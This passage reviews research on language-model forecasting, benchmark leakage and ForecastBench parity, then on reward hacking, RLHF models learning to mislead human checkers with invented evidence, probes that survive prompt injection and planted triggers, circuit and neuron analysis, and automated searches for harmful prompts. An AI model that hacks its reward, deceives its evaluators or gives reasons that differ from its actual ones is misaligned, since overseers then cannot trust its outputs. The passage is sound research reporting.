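Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han jointly led the group's next attempt, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), with Steinhardt as the last author. The team first tested 14 language models without access to news. Most did about as well as always answering 50%, or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. The team then built a three-stage system around such models.

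1. **Search.** A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. For an election, it might look up campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. A cheaper model rates the articles for relevance, using only the title and the first 250 words, and then summarizes the useful ones. The system keeps the 15 most relevant summaries.
2. **Reasoning.** GPT-4 restates the question, gives arguments for and against the event, and weighs them to reach a first estimate. It then checks whether it is overconfident and considers how often similar events have happened before. A second version of GPT-4 does this without step-by-step instructions, because the researchers had trained it on 6,000 examples of successful reasoning.
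3. **Aggregation.** Each of the two versions makes three forecasts. The system combines all six with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outlying values.

To get training examples, the researchers generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning about old questions and kept those whose forecasts beat the human crowd's. Training on all of these could have made the model overconfident, since an overconfident forecast is sometimes more accurate by luck. The researchers therefore discarded any reasoning whose forecast differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points, which left 13,253 pieces.

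On 914 test questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. It closed about half the gap between GPT-4 alone and the crowd. The crowd is a demanding standard because a combined forecast usually beats most of the individual forecasts in it. Most of the system's gain came from adding news. Without news or the specially trained model, the score was 0.206, and adding news alone improved it to 0.186.

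The system did best when the crowd was unsure. It rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the evidence was clear, and Halawi and colleagues suspected that its safety training had taught it to hedge. They also had it answer only when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question was fairly new, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. It then narrowly beat the crowd, scoring 0.240 to 0.247, but this covered 22% of the forecasts, and the system needs the crowd's forecast to know when to answer. Averaging the two forecasts is more practical. With four times as much weight on the crowd's, the average scored 0.146 on the full test, slightly better than the crowd alone.

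### How answers leak into tests on past events

Researchers test forecasters on past events to avoid waiting years for results, but they can easily reveal the answers by accident, most obviously through a model's training data. To prevent this, Halawi and colleagues used only test questions that opened after June 1, 2023, their models' knowledge cutoff.

News articles are another source of leaks. If an article's listed date is too early, it can reveal events from after the day a model is supposed to be forecasting from. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of about 18.8 million articles for training and testing AI forecasters, takes dates from each web page's publication data. If there are none, it uses the date a crawler saved the page. It also screens separately for text that gives away an outcome.

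A subtler leak comes from the choice of simulated dates. A question such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023 resolves early only if the answer is yes. If researchers spread their test dates between the question's opening and its resolution, a model could learn that closely spaced dates mean yes. Halawi and colleagues instead set the dates by the official closing date, which was known from the start, and dropped any that came after the answer was known. For a question scheduled to stay open for 70 days, the five dates fall roughly 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after it opens.

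### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench avoids these leaks because its questions are about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and Halawi, Zhang and Chen helped write the paper that introduced it. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the rest are generated from data series such as share prices.

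In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. These questions are arguably the better test because many require judgment about one-off events.

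"Indistinguishable" means only that the data did not reveal a difference. The institute acknowledged that many of the systems' confidence intervals overlap, and said the results were more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with AI systems being ahead. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems had answered different questions since then. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical correction for question difficulty, and this correction becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

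Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and had hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but this is a fair point about what the benchmark measures. Its other main objection was to models copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

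*The Copier Line*, published under the pseudonym Dominus (2026), examined this by comparing 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. This seriously weakens the case for treating a respectable score as a sign of independent judgment. It weakens the parity claim less, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. Their Brier score on the market questions was 0.017 better than the market's and Cassi's was 0.022 better, leads that copying alone would not produce.

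Luck might explain Cassi's result. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster warned that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Dominus argued that it was fair to test Cassi without correcting for the number of systems because the institute had already singled it out. But the institute had chosen Cassi for its high rank on the same leaderboard, so the objection still has some force. The human score in the comparison also comes from only 57 resolved market questions.

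Tournaments on Metaculus avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, in the same season, and the AI systems can't see their answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems finished 20.03 points per question behind the professionals, on a scale where zero means the teams did equally well. Metaculus reported a gap of only 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, based on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 for the summer. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. Good Judgment had cited these tournaments as evidence that professionals win by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but no longer is.

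The best human forecasters still have an edge over AI systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. Given these results and those from ForecastBench, AI systems are likely about as accurate as professional forecasters on ordinary, fairly short-term questions.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He thinks researchers should now test them on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts of how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Such forecasts would be more useful for making decisions, but they are harder to score because the election will have only one outcome.

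## What has the group found about how language models work and why they misbehave?

*Concrete Problems* explained reward hacking with an imaginary office robot. By 2022 researchers had seen many real cases, but nobody had systematically studied when it happens. Alexander Pan, then still at Caltech, led work on whether more capable systems hack rewards more.

### When a more capable system does worse

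In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI agents on each of nine flawed proxy rewards, then scored them on the true aim. In four simulations, the agents controlled cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave too little weight to something that mattered, such as the number of lane changes. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in only part of the road network. The researchers also compared neural networks of very different sizes.

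In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true aim included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and all ten drive at 20 meters per second, the average is 20. If it stops, it never finishes its commute, but the other nine can drive at 25 and the average is 22.5.

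Five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the true aim. In four of those cases, the behavior changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Developers who test small versions of a system first therefore get little warning of such a change from the trend in those versions.

The other four proxies didn't cause this damage. In Riverraid, for example, the researchers rewarded networks for surviving without shooting much, and larger networks also scored more points. The researchers chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The experiments do show that a tolerable proxy can become harmful as networks become more capable.

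For many language models, the proxy is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is rewarded for answers that the second model predicts people will approve of. Steinhardt warned in 2023 that a model trained this way might learn to fool its judges. Wen, Zhong and seven colleagues, including Steinhardt, tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. Training barely improved the model's accuracy. But on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence.

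On programming problems from APPS, people accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. People with more time would presumably catch more mistakes, but Wen and colleagues considered untimed expert checking too expensive for large-scale training.

They also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It did no better than chance, although the same method had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

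### Looking for what a model knows

Researchers usually train a probe on examples whose answers they know. This doesn't help with questions that people can't answer reliably, which are the ones where approval is a poor guide. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, a way to train a probe without any answers.

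The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals. The researchers write each question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No," and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No," so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe then turns the two sets of activations into two probabilities: *p*⁺, that the "Yes" version is true, and *p*⁻, that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms as small as possible:

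- Consistency: [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²
- Confidence: [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, which is consistent but useless. The second term penalizes that answer, because the term is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
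|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same sum even though their answers are opposite. The method therefore sorts questions into two groups but doesn't show which group is "yes." In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to choose the labeling without knowing the answers.

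Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much more information than the first probe recovered.

The researchers also tested whether the probe would still work when a model's own answers got worse. They began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, which a model might imitate. For the question-answering model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled by the prompt, so this result depends largely on one model.

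In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both terms, although Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms would be zero, even though the probe ignores whether the answers are true.

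The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review. (They may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged.)

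The Alice case is the more serious problem. Representing what many different people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expected there to be many such sets of beliefs, which would make it hard to check each one. They also found that a standard statistical method that ignores consistency gave answers similar to those from Contrast-Consistent Search. The original accuracy figures still stand, but there is little reason to assume that what the probe finds is the model's knowledge.

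A later method tries to determine something easier to check, whether a model has correctly represented its input text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, give the example of a text stating that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. A monitor has to find the names and jobs in the activations and also match each person to the right job. The researchers identified a part of the activations, the binding subspace, in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist." Their probes use it to produce statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

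The researchers trained these probes on simple English templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes remained accurate in three situations where the model's answers did not fit the text: when the input contained instructions meant to hijack the model, when someone had planted a hidden trigger in the model, and when gender bias distorted its answers. This is better evidence than the UnifiedQA result for the claim that a model can represent something correctly and still answer wrongly. However, the tests in the preprint of *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* used a closed world with a finite list of properties, so a monitor of this kind would miss any fact its designers had not listed.

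### How GPT-2 small picks "Mary"

A probe can show that a model contains some information, but not how the model uses it. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that together carry out one task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They did the work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, with Steinhardt as the last author.

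The task is to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to." The model nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John." It has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. Three groups of heads do most of the work:

- **Duplicate token heads** are active at the second "John." They attend to the first "John" and pass on the information that this name has appeared before, and where.
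- **S-inhibition heads** (the S stands for "subject") are active at the final "to." They use that information to turn the next group's attention away from "John."
- **Name mover heads** are also active at the final "to." They attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to.

Four other groups bring the total to 26 heads. Two of these groups help detect the repeated name. A third lowers the scores of the names it attends to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The last group, the backup heads, was a surprise. When the researchers disabled all the name mover heads, the backup heads took over, so the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%.

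The researchers found the circuit by working backward from the model's output. They replaced one head's activations with those it would have if the sentence contained three unrelated names instead. If the model's preference for "Mary" then dropped sharply, the head mattered, and they looked for earlier heads that influenced it.

The researchers tested the finished circuit in several ways. The main test, called faithfulness, was whether the circuit could do the task without the other heads. They replaced the activations of each head outside the circuit with that head's average activations over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps general information, such as the fact that a name should come next, but removes information about which name. On average, the full model scored the correct name 3.56 points above the wrong one. The circuit's margin was within 0.46 points of that, which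 is 87% of the full model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses, as the backup heads show. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and model did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 points, almost as large as the original preference, so the circuit was clearly incomplete.

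Knowing the circuit did lead to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding text alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

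### Later doubts about the tests

The 87% figure depends heavily on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes, such as cutting individual connections between heads instead of replacing a head's whole output. With that change, and with the circuit limited to the word positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the typical score was well over 100%. This means the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did, so it still failed to reproduce the model's behavior.

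Scores also varied greatly from sentence to sentence. An average can hide this, since a circuit that scores 20% on one sentence and 180% on another averages a perfect 100%. Miller and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. For example, if researchers replace activations with zeros, the circuit must also contain whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

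Another problem is that GPT-2 small makes very few mistakes on this task, so a circuit can score well without explaining any of them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked the model's right and wrong answers separately. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Adding 63 combinations of heads and word positions to the circuit raised its match with the model's wrong answers to about 75% on new sentences and hardly changed its match with the right ones. The original test gave researchers little reason to look for these missing parts of the model.

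This matters for safety because people usually want the failures explained. The circuit may still be right about how the model succeeds. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that faithfulness scores can favor the worse of two circuits of the same size, but it also reports 99% agreement for the published circuit on sentences held back for testing.

### From attention heads to neurons

Wang and colleagues examined only attention heads, but the model also relies on layers of neurons, which are much smaller units. When the team disabled all of these layers except the first, the model couldn't do the task. A common view is that a single neuron responds to too many unrelated things to be worth interpreting, so many researchers train an additional network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the activations into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret.

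Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this extra step may be unnecessary. The work came from Transluce and Stanford, with Steinhardt and Schwettmann as the last two authors. Earlier comparisons measured the output of each layer, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between these circuits and those found with sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's ability to match verbs to singular and plural subjects.

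They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. When they adjusted a single neuron in another group, the model answered with the state instead of the capital for most of the 50 questions they tried.

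Such interventions are stronger evidence than a faithfulness score alone, because they change the answer in the way the explanation predicts. But the explanation covers fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the Dallas circuit, and changing the neurons grouped under the general idea of a state did not change the model's top answer. The 200-neuron result also relies on replacing activations with averages, so the doubts about that kind of test apply to it too.

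### Models that explain models

Arora and colleagues could label the neurons only because another Transluce system had already described them. That system used language models to write 20 descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that best helped a separate model predict when the neuron would be active. Ruiqi Zhong had earlier led similar work in the Berkeley group on systems that compare two large collections of text and describe in words how they differ. Docent, a related Transluce tool, helps people search and summarize AI agent transcripts that are too long to read.

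In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a system to explain another model's activations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), an encoder reduces the activations to a list of 16 concepts, chosen from 32,768. A decoder, which is itself a language model, receives these concepts and a question about the other model's behavior, and writes an answer. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, the concepts it chooses have to be useful for many questions. A person can trace the answer back to the concepts, since they are the decoder's only information about the activations.

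Most of the training needs no human labels. The researchers cut passages of web text into three parts and feed the first two to the model under study. The encoder summarizes the model's activations from the second part, and the decoder learns to predict the third. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about what the model has assumed about its user, such as whether the user is married.

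The system eventually did about as well as LatentQA on questions about users' age and gender, which were not part of this practice. LatentQA, an earlier method from work led by Pan, gives its decoder the full activations. The quality of the concepts improved with more training data but leveled off after about 100 million tokens.

In one case, a model refused a harmful request and gave the user's safety as its reason, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, but Huang and colleagues rightly called this kind of use speculative. An active concept may have had no effect on the refusal, and its description comes from another automated system. Some descriptions also need interpreting. For example, when a model assumed that its user was male, two of the relevant concepts were described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis."

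In July 2026, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues released *WeirdChat*, a catalog of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. It doesn't try to explain the behavior. The patterns range from fairly harmless, such as making up a user's name, to dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm.

The researchers used two methods to search for single prompts that would trigger such behavior. One used access to a model's internals to improve prompts step by step, and the other generated and tested many prompts. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, then judged each response by answering a list of yes-or-no questions.

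An automated search tends to exploit any gap in such a list. An early version of the list counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. People therefore reviewed the transcripts, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'. Gemma 4 31B is also one of the six models in the catalog, so it judged some of its own responses.

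Finally, the researchers grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behavior occurs. The rates range from about 1% to nearly 100% of responses, but they apply only to the prompts the search found. A model could misbehave in half of its responses to a prompt that nobody would normally type, yet almost never misbehave in ordinary use. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require a representative sample of real conversations. The number of patterns found for each model is a poor guide to which model is safest, because it also depends on how hard the researchers searched and how well their methods suited that model. A catalog of single prompts also leaves out problems that develop over a long conversation.

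The catalog gives researchers failures they can reproduce and study. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why, and they suggest testing which parts of the prompt cause the switch to Russian, tracing it to the training data, or looking inside the model.
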